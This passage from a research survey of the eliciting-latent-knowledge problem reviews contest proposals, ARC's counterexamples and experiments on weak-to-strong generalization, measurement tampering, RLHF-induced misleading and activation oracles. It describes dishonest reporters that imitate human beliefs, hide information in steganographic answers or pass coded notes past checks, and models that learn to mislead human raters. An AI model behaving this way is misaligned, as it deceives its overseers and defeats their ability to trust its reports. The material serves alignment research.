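The proposal included two counterexamples. The second part could ask "what was the input" and then do all the thinking itself. Or the two parts could use steganography, exchanging information hidden from people in normal-looking answers. Krakovna and colleagues suggested penalising long or unpredictable answers, and training another network to recognise questions and answers that don't look human. They also noted that passing all information through questions and answers might make the forecasts worse, which would violate the competitiveness requirement. The loss might be small if a summary such as "the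 diamond is in the room" contains most of the information needed for the forecast.

The Alignment Research Center replied to this whole family of proposals that the reporter can essentially always use a simple hidden code. Suppose an answer has ten places where either of two wordings would do. The choice of wordings can then carry ten bits, while an honest "yes" or "no" carries at most one. The reporter can also send information by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. Reading such a code takes very little computation. Since this counterexample required no real extra assumption, the proposals it defeated received only honourable mentions.

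Someone asked Krakovna and colleagues how their penalties would stop steganography, which did not seem to have simple solutions. They replied that a penalty on unpredictable answers would discourage arbitrary changes of wording, assuming that coded answers are less predictable than true ones. But they conceded that "the general case of steganography is not addressed by simple approaches". Another entrant proposed, in *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, making the reporter useful to the predicting AI itself, and agreed that hidden information is the proposal's biggest flaw.

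Stronger proposals made it harder for the reporter to hide a code in its answers. Some removed everything from an answer except its meaning, or limited the questions to ones with a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately.

The reporter then has to encode its message in its choice of a whole consistent story. If the footage leaves 20 independent details open and each has two equally plausible values, there are $2^{20}$ stories, or about a million. By choosing one of them, the reporter sends 20 bits without contradicting itself or the footage. Developers could avoid asking about some of these details, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, but they have to ask about the ones that matter for the vault. Wherever people think tampering is possible, the footage leaves a lot open,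 including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. If the reporter uses its answer about tampering as part of its code, that answer will sometimes be false.

Choosing and decoding such stories efficiently may be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center could imagine cases where it is feasible and used those as counterexamples, but considered this a substantive additional assumption. Proposals that could be countered only with this assumption therefore won prizes. The dispute about them is over how much computation it takes to lie consistently, which was also the unresolved question about consistency checks.

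Replacing the second AI with a person who has to forecast the footage doesn't help. If a recorded loop is about to show a diamond, "the diamond is on the pedestal" is an excellent hint about what will appear on screen, and probably a better one than a true account of the hacked camera, because the person might not know how to use that account. A human simulator gives answers that fit the predicted footage, so they are more useful for forecasting it than honest answers. Developers could object that the simulator has to compute all that footage first, but this is the same idea as the penalty on late reading, and it has the same counterexample, the robber who tampers before he steals.

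### Borrowing the human's model

In a related proposal, a helper AI that thinks in human concepts has to understand the predictor. The predictor computes for a while, and the reporter translates the predictor's state into the human's net. The helper does inference in that net, perhaps much better than a person could. The reporter then translates the result back, and the predictor uses it to finish the forecast.

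If the reporter is a human simulator, this saves no work, because the predictor has to do the human's reasoning itself before it can fill in the human's net. An honest translation might let the helper do part of the predictor's work, so training for efficient prediction would seem to favour honest translation.

But there are other ways to get work out of the helper. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation. The reporter can describe a room with a computer that is running exactly this calculation, and whose output will determine what happens next. This description would have almost nothing to do with the vault, but the helper would have to do the calculation to find out what happens, and the predictor could then read off the result. The Alignment Research Center argues that this would be an essentially optimal way to use the helper if it spent nearly all its time on the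 calculation.

This is a somewhat strange way for a predictor to behave, but the objection doesn't depend on the imaginary computer. The proposal rewards any translation that makes the helper useful, whether or not it is honest.

### Answers that change smoothly

Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. He won $20,000 in the first of the contest's two rounds, in which the Alignment Research Center awarded $70,000 in total. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists no larger award.

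In a hypothetical series of robberies, the robber puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond still in place, and then steals the diamond. The first screen takes one second to go up, and each later screen takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two milliseconds and is the first one fast enough to fit between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, because nearly the same thing happened. A human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine robberies but safe in the tenth.

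The jump has a mathematical explanation. A human simulator reasons backwards from observations to the world, and the inverse of a continuous function need not be continuous. To penalise jumps, developers could take two scenes in which the predictor's states, $z$ and $z'$, are close together, and ask about something that should vary smoothly, such as an object's position. If $r(q,z)$ is the reporter's answer as a number, one possible penalty is

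$$R_{\text{jump}}=\frac{|r(q,z)-r(q,z')|}{\lVert z-z'\rVert}.$$

This assumes that similar states of the predictor represent similar situations. The breaker chooses a predictor for which this is false, such as one that describes the world as a list of sentences. Removing "not" from "the robber has not reached the pedestal" barely changes the list but greatly changes the situation it describes. The direct translator's answers then also change abruptly between similar states, and a human simulator's answers may easily be closer to continuous.

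Developers could try to make the predictor learn a smoother representation, for instance one where the footage depends continuously on the representation, or one where the scene changes continuously over time. It is unclear whether such a representation exists in general, and the world itself is not always smooth. If a ball rolls towards a ridge, a tiny change in its momentum can decide which side it is on a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had neither seen nor found a definition of continuity under which the direct translator reliably does better.

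### Reading less of the predictor

The penalty on late reading relied on the human simulator's need for the predicted footage, and several entrants suggested other ways to exploit that need. Some proposed penalizing the reporter for every variable it reads. Others proposed training a network, called a "reconstructor", to work out the footage from only the activations the reporter used. They would penalize the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded, because the reporter would then have had enough information to simulate a viewer.

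If the reporter can read different activations for each scene, these proposals have almost the same weakness as the penalty on late reading, because working out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether this counted as a new counterexample, but most of the proposals had another element that required a more complicated reply.

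Developers could give the reporter a small, fixed set of activations for each question, so that it can't choose which ones to use. This would work for a predictor organised like a map, where the answer to a question about the pedestal is always in the same place. But a predictor might instead store claims in a list, in the order it derives them. The fact about the diamond could then be anywhere on the list, and an honest reporter with access to only a fixed part of it often couldn't answer. This counterexample depends on the predictor storing information this way, which is plausible.

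The remaining option is to show each of many reporters a random selection of activations. With luck, some selections are sufficient for translation but not for simulation, and at least a few of the reporters turn out honest. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation does. Suppose that each activation has an even chance of being selected, and that there are 200 separate groups of five activations, any one of which reveals what people will see. A selection has only a 1 in 32 chance of containing all of a particular group, but the chance that it contains all of at least one group is $1-(31/32)^{200}$, or about 99.8%. Nearly every selection that allows translation would then allow simulation too. More elaborate ways of selecting activations might improve the odds without removing the problem.

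### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an anonymous entrant called "P", proposed using another model, the compressor, to turn the predictor's state into a much shorter message $Z$, which is all the reporter sees. $Z$ must be sufficient to answer a large set of questions, but developers penalise the compressor for the length of $Z$, or for how well a further AI can reconstruct the footage from it. A reporter that can't tell from $Z$ what people saw should be less able to report what they would believe.

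The breaker replies by simulating the human inside the compressor. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions, and so $2^{20}$ possible sets of answers. The compressor works out how likely each set would seem to a person who saw the footage, and gives likelier sets shorter codes. In an optimal code, a set with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a set with probability 1/8 takes three. The message then contains nothing about the footage beyond what the answers imply, and it reproduces every mistake people would make.

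Such a message is also shorter than one that leaves the translating to the reporter, which would have to include details of the predictor's state that mean nothing to people. But the obvious way to work out the probabilities is to go through every world that a person would consider possible, which would take an infeasible amount of computation. The breaker therefore has to assume that there is an approximation that takes much less. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this is a further pessimistic assumption and that the proposal does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. It expects that in practice the best compressor would translate some things honestly and imitate people on others.

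### Changing one fact and watching the rest

Abram Demski's entry was the only winner that used the reporter to experiment on the predictor. A person first asks the reporter questions about a scene, then picks a question and an answer different from the reporter's. The training process searches for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, then reruns all the later steps of the predictor's computation. The reporter answers more questions about the altered scene, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

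For example, suppose the vault is quiet and the person asks for a version in which the alarm light is flashing. With a direct translator, the smallest change switches on the alarm in the predictor's model of the vault. Guards may then come running, but there is still no burglar. A plain human simulator depends on the footage, so the smallest change puts a flashing light on the screen. The simulator then answers as a person would who watched that footage and suspected a burglar. The person who requested the change knows that only the alarm is different, so this answer looks wrong and the reporter loses points.

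The experiment is easiest to carry out if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, but the example of the list of claims shows that this is not always possible. Without a fixed set, the smallest change might not be a real intervention on the alarm.

The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that exploits this. It checks one part of the predictor's computation, the "signal", and simulates a human if the signal looks normal. If somebody has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded note, such as "suppose the alarm had gone off by itself", and simulates a human who looks at the scene with this in mind. Writing the note may require changing only a few numbers, whereas a real intervention might require changing thousands. The search for the smallest change therefore finds the note, and the resulting answers are plausible because they come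 from a simulated person who knows about the alarm.

### A series of reporters

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed training many predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each. Each reporter after the first is penalized only for how it differs from the previous one. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may well be the simplest way to answer questions, so the first reporter should be honest. After that, a small update to the existing translation should always receive a smaller penalty than a switch to human simulation.

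In an example with invented numbers, the first translator takes 100 bits, each update takes 50, and a human simulator takes 1,000. By the hundredth predictor, the translator takes 5,050 bits, about five times as many as the simulator, so an ordinary complexity penalty would select the simulator. But at every step, updating the translator takes only 50 bits, compared with 1,000 for switching to the simulator, so the reporter stays honest. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later change is small.

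The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, one can predict by following single cells or by following gliders and other objects, and there may be no method in between. A predictor could adopt a new method gradually, for example by averaging the new method's forecasts with the old one's and giving the new ones a weight of 1% at first. The reporter can't adapt gradually. To keep reporting honestly, it has to add a translator for the new method all at once, which might take 5,000 bits, while a human simulator might take only 1,000. The reporter may then translate honestly when a fact is stored in the old form and simulate people when it is stored in the new one.

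A predictor that uses two methods might also learn to convert between them, for example by turning gliders into cells where it needs more detail. The reporter could then use the conversion to extend its old translation. The breaker has to assume that the predictor would improve more by using the same number of bits to refine the new method than to learn the conversion. ARC found this easy to assume because it was already considering cases where translation is more complex than either method of prediction.

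Other entrants suggested training the reporter in simulated vaults, where developers know the right answers. The simulations would have to be extremely realistic and varied for honesty to carry over to the real world. Learned simulators could provide more realism, but developers would then need to elicit the simulators' latent knowledge, which is the ELK problem again. Another suggestion was to train many reporters and keep those whose answers agree. This helps only if some of them are already honest. If training favours a particular kind of human simulator, the reporters whose answers agree will be human simulators.

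### Is there a general argument?

Most of these proposals reward something that direct translators do and plain human simulators don't do. The breaker then describes a human simulator with an added trick that produces the same measurement. Write $C_T$ for the cost of the direct translator, $C_H$ for the cost of the plain human simulator, and $k$ for the cost of the trick, all measured in parameters or computation. If both reporters do equally well on everything else, training favours the dishonest one whenever

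$$C_H+k<C_T.$$

The contest's list of features allows the breaker to make $C_T-C_H$ as large as necessary, so a proposal fails in the worst case if a human simulator can fake the rewarded behaviour with a fixed increase in $C_H$. This argument also covers proposals that nobody has made yet. It explains why the breaker could use random seeds and scrambled simulators, which add only a fixed amount to $C_H$.

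Nobody has shown that every such behaviour can be imitated with little computation. If the computation needed for the trick grows with the predictor as fast as the computation needed for translation, the inequality may never hold. This might be true of hiding a code in a consistent story and of compressing a scene by way of human beliefs. In these cases ARC had to assume that an efficient trick exists, so a builder who could prove that none exists would win the round.

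Repairs based on continuity or fixed sets of activations fail because, for some predictors, the direct translator itself gives answers that jump or can't get the facts it needs. The human simulator then doesn't have to imitate anything, so making imitation harder doesn't help. A builder would need a property that honest translation has with every predictor.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) grouped about 90% of the 197 proposals into families and had an objection to each family. The proposals were not independent, because the entrants had all read the same report and the same list of counterexamples. Their ideas converged more than ARC had expected, and at a high level, ARC had already considered most of the approaches. The proposals' failure is decent evidence that no simple addition to the reporter's loss will work in the worst case, but much weaker evidence about methods that start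 from a different description of the problem.

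## Experiments on training with questions humans can answer

The counterexamples don't show which reporter an actual training run will produce. To test this, researchers need questions on which a direct translator and a human simulator would disagree, and they must know the right answers. Most experiments arrange this by using training labels from a labeler who knows less than the experimenters.

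### Strong models with weak teachers

In the main experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the 2023 work that compared random and systematic label errors, a small language model, the supervisor, learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples for a larger model, the student. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

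$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}},$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, whereas a student that only predicted its supervisor's labels would close none of the gap. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually closed only about 10%.

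This test can distinguish the two reporters because they disagree wherever the supervisor is wrong. The students behaved like a mixture of both. They often agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and a student agrees with it on 75%, they must share a mistake on at least 5%.

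Longer training made the copying worse. On the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors improved at first and then got worse, all within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping each student at its best point would have closed about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise concludes that a strong model should not train for too long on a weak model's labels, because it starts to fit the errors in those labels.

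More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers strengthened this effect with the extra loss term that raised the share of the gap closed to around 80%. It rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. Write $f$ for the student's probability that the answer is "yes", $w$ for the supervisor's label, and $\hat f$ for the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. The total loss is

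$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits its target. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75 early in training, so most of the loss came from the student's own opinion.

The researchers also tried two methods that resemble ARC's repairs: stronger weight decay, which is one way of penalising complexity, and a penalty on giving different answers to rephrased versions of the same question. Neither brought a significant improvement, but the researchers had not tuned the methods carefully, so these results are only weak evidence against them.

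These results don't establish that big models naturally prefer to report what they know, because the students' pretraining had not specifically taught them to predict what a small language model would say. Almost all the pretraining text came from people, so a human supervisor may be much easier for a model to simulate, and larger models should be better at it. In the experiment that put the supervisor's opinion in every prompt, the students closed almost none of the gap, which supports this worry.

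Pretraining also makes the test easier because the students had probably read human discussions of similar questions, so their best answer would usually match a well-informed person's. To check whether the effect depends on this, the researchers ran an experiment with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It therefore closed about 41% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, without having seen human answers beforehand. The categories were still ordinary human ones, such as kinds of animal, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that is hard to express in human concepts.

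### From easy questions to hard ones

The baseline method assumes that the training labels are right and that the later questions are only harder. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this situation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mainly with the language model Llama 2 70B. They either put eight or ten solved questions in the model's prompt or trained the model on 160. The questions covered science, general knowledge and arithmetic, and they sorted them into easy and hard ones by measures such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps.

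They then compared three scores on the hard questions: with easy examples, with hard examples, and with none. If a model gets 50% right without examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the benefit of the hard ones. In the experiments, this share was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the examples were far easier than the questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples provided 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples only 57%.

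Training on easy examples could even work better than training on hard ones if people made more mistakes in labelling the hard ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the model did better on hard science questions after training on the easy examples. This supports asking only about cases that people are sure of, which is one part of the baseline method.

A side experiment with chess puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had a less encouraging result. Models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they were trained on. On the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or more on the scale used for chess players, they did about as well as models with no such training, or slightly worse. Correct labels on easy cases therefore don't always bring out what a model can do on hard ones.

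Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may lead a model to answer from some internal representation of truth that would work the same way at any level of difficulty, which would be direct translation. The model's scores are evidence against a reporter that simulates somebody who knows only third-grade science, because that reporter would fail the college questions. But a reporter that simulates a well-educated person would pass, since well-educated people wrote the answer key. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

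### A vault written in Python

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the SmartVault. Each example is a snippet of Python code in which a list representing the vault initially contains a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" then run several commands that may remove objects, add decoys or rewrite parts of the program. After that, three measurements record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

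In one example, the vault also contains a rock as hard as a diamond, and the protector has rewritten the code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and description. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. Roger and colleagues call such a case a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements give the same result because the diamond is in the vault.

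The training data had 5,000 trusted snippets, generated from simple commands that can't fool all the measurements. It also had 20,000 untrusted snippets, of which 10% were fake positives and 40% were real positives. The labels gave only the measurement results. A code language model with 350 million parameters first learned to predict these results quite accurately. The researchers then tried to turn it into a classifier for whether the diamond was really there.

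They scored each classifier by AUROC, here the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. A reporter that perfectly predicted the measurements would score 0.5, because the measurements look the same in both cases. The score therefore distinguishes honest translation from predicting the measurements, a strategy similar to human simulation.

The baseline method is to train only on the trusted snippets. Several other techniques did much better on the diamond data. The best, which scored 0.93, used the untrusted snippets in which the three measurements disagreed. A disagreement means that somebody has fooled some of the measurements but not all, so the classifier learned to recognise signs of tampering from these failed attempts. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how good this is. They write in one place that their techniques come close to a classifier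 trained on the true answers, and in another that none of them does.

The other datasets were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may fake its bank records instead. Simple classifiers were trained on trusted stories, using the internal state of a model that had learned to predict the auditor's findings. They scored well below 0.5 because they had learned some feature that made the fakes look better than the real successes. Using disagreements between measurements helped here too, but far from perfectly. In a dataset about whether computer programs are correct, no technique did better than the simple baselines.

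In one variant of the stories, the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and training produced something very like a human simulator. The technique that had worked best now failed. Roger and colleagues think this was because the classifier had learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence rather than whether there was any tampering. Training the whole model on the same labels, instead of only a simple classifier on top of it, raised some versions' scores to between 0.90 and 0.95, so the kind of reporter the labels produce can depend on the training method.

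It is unclear how much the model in the diamond experiment understood the code. When the researchers replaced the Python keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the model relied largely on patterns in the artificial data. A different problem with the stories is that GPT-4 also decided whether the profit was real. And since the examples were fixed in advance, nobody searched for tampering that the classifiers would miss. That search makes rare mistakes so dangerous in the original SmartVault.

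### Answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) involves human judgement more directly. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a chatbot to get high scores from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

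The researchers trained two models with seven billion parameters each. The first answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They tried two rewards for it, one learned from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. The second model wrote programs and received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated the human raters, who in a trial wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

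The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it had a large effect on the raters:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
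|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Each question had two possible answers, and with the first reward, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle flaws. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

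This is good evidence that training on human approval can reward whatever convinces people. It is weaker evidence about latent knowledge, because a small model may argue persuasively for a wrong answer without knowing the right one. To identify a human simulator, Wen and colleagues would have needed to show that the model knew the right answer and gave a different one. The rewards also contained predictable mistakes, which the baseline method tries to avoid. People had only three minutes to check a claim about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

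### Reporters that read another model's activations

Christiano and colleagues imagined a reporter that takes the predictor's internal state and a question as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this. Each oracle started as a copy of its target model, the model whose activations it reads. The target models were three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B) and Claude Haiku 3.5.

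The prompt for an oracle contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector $v$ from the target model to the oracle's own activation $h$:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling gives every added vector the same length as the oracle's own activation, so that an unusually large vector doesn't outweigh that activation. The oracle then answers the question in words.

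The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. Anyone with the original text could check these answers.

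The tests used models that researchers had trained to conceal something. In one group, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing technique that examines a model's internals. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. In a third test, models had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, and the oracle again beat the other techniques that examine internals. The simple trick of making the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is..." beat the oracle on one of the three tests.

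The oracles were not trained on activations from these altered models, so they did more than repeat answers from training. But they might still not have used the target model's knowledge. An oracle could use the activations to reconstruct the target model's input text, and then answer from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as one reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. Such an oracle would be close to a human simulator, since it would report only what follows from the visible text and leave out any knowledge that only the target model has.

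An oracle couldn't find a secret word by reconstructing text that doesn't contain it, but it could in principle reconstruct and decode the coded instruction, which is in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues ran a cleaner test with models that had learned six facts, such as a favourite food, about each of 100 invented people. The target model read only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name one of the facts. With the full training data, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained versions. The Claude oracle was right 35% of the time, but more varied training data didn't improve its accuracy.

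These scores suggest that the oracles read some knowledge that isn't in the text but miss most of it. The target models themselves correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people. However, they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that is easy to read. The oracles also often guessed wrong without expressing doubt, because nothing in their training taught them to express it.

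The main limitation for ELK is that the secrets were simple human concepts, such as a word, a gender or a favourite food, so the oracle faced no ontology mismatch. Another difference is that the target model in these experiments conceals something and a separate reporter tries to discover it, whereas in ARC's counterexample the predictor need not conceal anything, because the problem is what the reporter has learned to say.

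### Coherent answers

One might try to avoid these difficulties by asking a model the same thing in many ways and looking for contradictions. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did something similar in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, but they didn't train any models, and their aim was to find out whether it is useful to describe language models as having beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases from each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

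Each case had 16 prompts: one for a numerical probability, two for a judgement on a scale, and thirteen for decisions, including bets at different odds. A statistical model used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1, the AI model's "belief", and used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable AI models, the predictions ranked the answers to different cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

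Smolin and Wilder also tested how much of this one could learn just by asking for a probability. Let $c_1$ be the accuracy of the ranking when the belief comes only from the stated probability, and $c_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy when it comes from all the answers except the one they want to predict. They calculated

$$\frac{c_1-0.5}{c_{\text{all}}-0.5}.$$

If the two accuracies were 0.87 and 0.90, the ratio would be $0.37/0.40$, or 92.5%. For the best models the ratio was over 90%, so the answer to a single question gave nearly as much information about the inferred belief as the other answers would have. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative, and these models also made different decisions when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

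This is useful for checking whether a model acts on what it says, but it doesn't show that the model says what it knows. A human simulator would do very well too, because it could give the probability a person would assign, then bet and choose patients for testing according to that probability. Its answers would be perfectly coherent and would contain all the person's mistakes.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a check that comes closer to testing for latent knowledge. They examined whether a model's decisions contained information about the true outcome that the inferred belief did not. For example, a model might assign two patients the same probability of disease but more often recommend a test for the one who was really ill. They typically found little such information in capable models. The check would still miss knowledge that affected none of the 16 answers, which is the case that worries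 ARC.

The experiments also suggest that a model may not always have a fixed belief to report. Two of the models wrote several lines of reasoning about the same case before giving a probability. About half of the variation in those probabilities depended on which reasoning came first. An honest answer from such a model would therefore describe what it has concluded so far, and it might reach a different conclusion on a new attempt.

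### When the experimenter doesn't know either

In all of these accuracy tests, the researchers could mark the answers because they already had them. Hase and colleagues used exam questions with reliable answer keys, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific problems. Roger and colleagues wrote the rules of their vault, and researchers had planted the secrets in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

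Planting the answer is the better method because the experimenter then knows something that an observer can't work out from the outputs. But the experimenter is in the same position as the operator who tampers with the vault's camera and then labels the scene. A reporter that simulates the experimenter would pass the test, and the test can't include tampering that relies on facts no human knows.

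Researchers also use the right answers to choose between training methods. The developers of the weak-to-strong methods checked them against correct labels many times, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. Roger and colleagues used the true labels to decide which techniques to include in the main part of their paper. Even small choices, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), can matter a lot. When Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles only on questions about hidden instructions, the best learning rate gave 91% on the test about the user's gender, and the second-best gave 65%.

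Developers facing questions nobody can answer would have no such guide. They could compare learning rates on the questions people can check, but both reporters may get all of those right. Stopping early has the same problem. On the language tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stopping at the point that looked best by the supervisor's labels closed about 10 percentage points less of the gap than stopping at the point that was actually best.

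One could instead test whether honest reporting holds up as the gap between labeller and model grows. If it did, that would be some reason to expect it to continue when people no longer know the answers. The existing trends are mixed. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but third-grade examples helped less with college questions than eighth-grade examples did, and training on easy chess puzzles did not improve performance on the hardest ones. None of these experiments included a model that knew more than every human about the test questions.

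A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers start out thinking there is a 40% chance that their reporter is a direct translator, a 40% chance that it simulates an ordinary observer, and a 20% chance that it simulates the best-informed person who could mark the test. If the test includes enough cases that fool ordinary observers, only a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will fail. A pass raises the chance that the reporter is a direct translator to $0.4/(0.4+0.2)$, or about 67%. More tests with known answers would not change that figure, because both remaining kinds of reporter would pass them all.

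## Methods that do without human answers

A human simulator does well in training because its answers match the ones people gave. To reduce or remove this advantage, several methods use few human answers or none. They rely instead on some property that a model's knowledge has and that other features inside the model may lack.

Many of these methods use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs, for example, the probability that a statement is true. Training the probe doesn't change the model. A probe is about the simplest possible reporter, since it usually just computes a weighted sum of the activations.

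### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers add "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, run a language model on both, and record its activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. The loss for one question is

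$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "cats are mammals" and 0.2 to the negation, the loss is $(0.9-0.8)^2+0.2^2=0.05$, compared with 0.25 for a probe that answers 0.5 twice. The loss is zero for a probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to its negation, but also for one that does the reverse, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever reading did better on the test questions, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose the reading without labels in principle.

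CCS was 71.2% accurate across ten datasets and five models of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, closer to ELK, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to make the model continue with wrong answers. This didn't work on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. With the same prompt, CCS scored 83.8% on UnifiedQA, slightly more than without it.

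These results raised hopes for more than a small gain in accuracy. Fabien Roger's 2023 post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* suggests that unsupervised methods might be less likely to recover merely "what a human would say", though Roger also thought that people had become too excited about the results.

The loss gives no reason for this hope. In the vault example, the direct translator gave a probability of 3% that the diamond was on its pedestal and 97% that it wasn't. The human simulator gave 99.9% and 0.1%. Each pair adds up to 1, so the first term is zero for both. The second term is $0.03^2=0.0009$ for the translator and $0.001^2=0.000001$ for the simulator. On this scene CCS would slightly favour the simulator, because the fooled people are more confident than the predictor.

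### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a general version of this objection. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe could answer 1 and 0 for questions with the property, and 0 and 1 for the rest. This probe would have zero loss, although its answers would have nothing to do with truth. They also proved that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, one can change any probe's answers to follow an arbitrary property without changing its loss.

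These theorems show only that such probes exist. A weighted sum of activations may not express them, and training may not find them. The outcome depends on inductive bias, as it does for the human simulator and the direct translator.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt asked whether a film review was positive, and they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. Which feature a probe found depended on its random starting weights.

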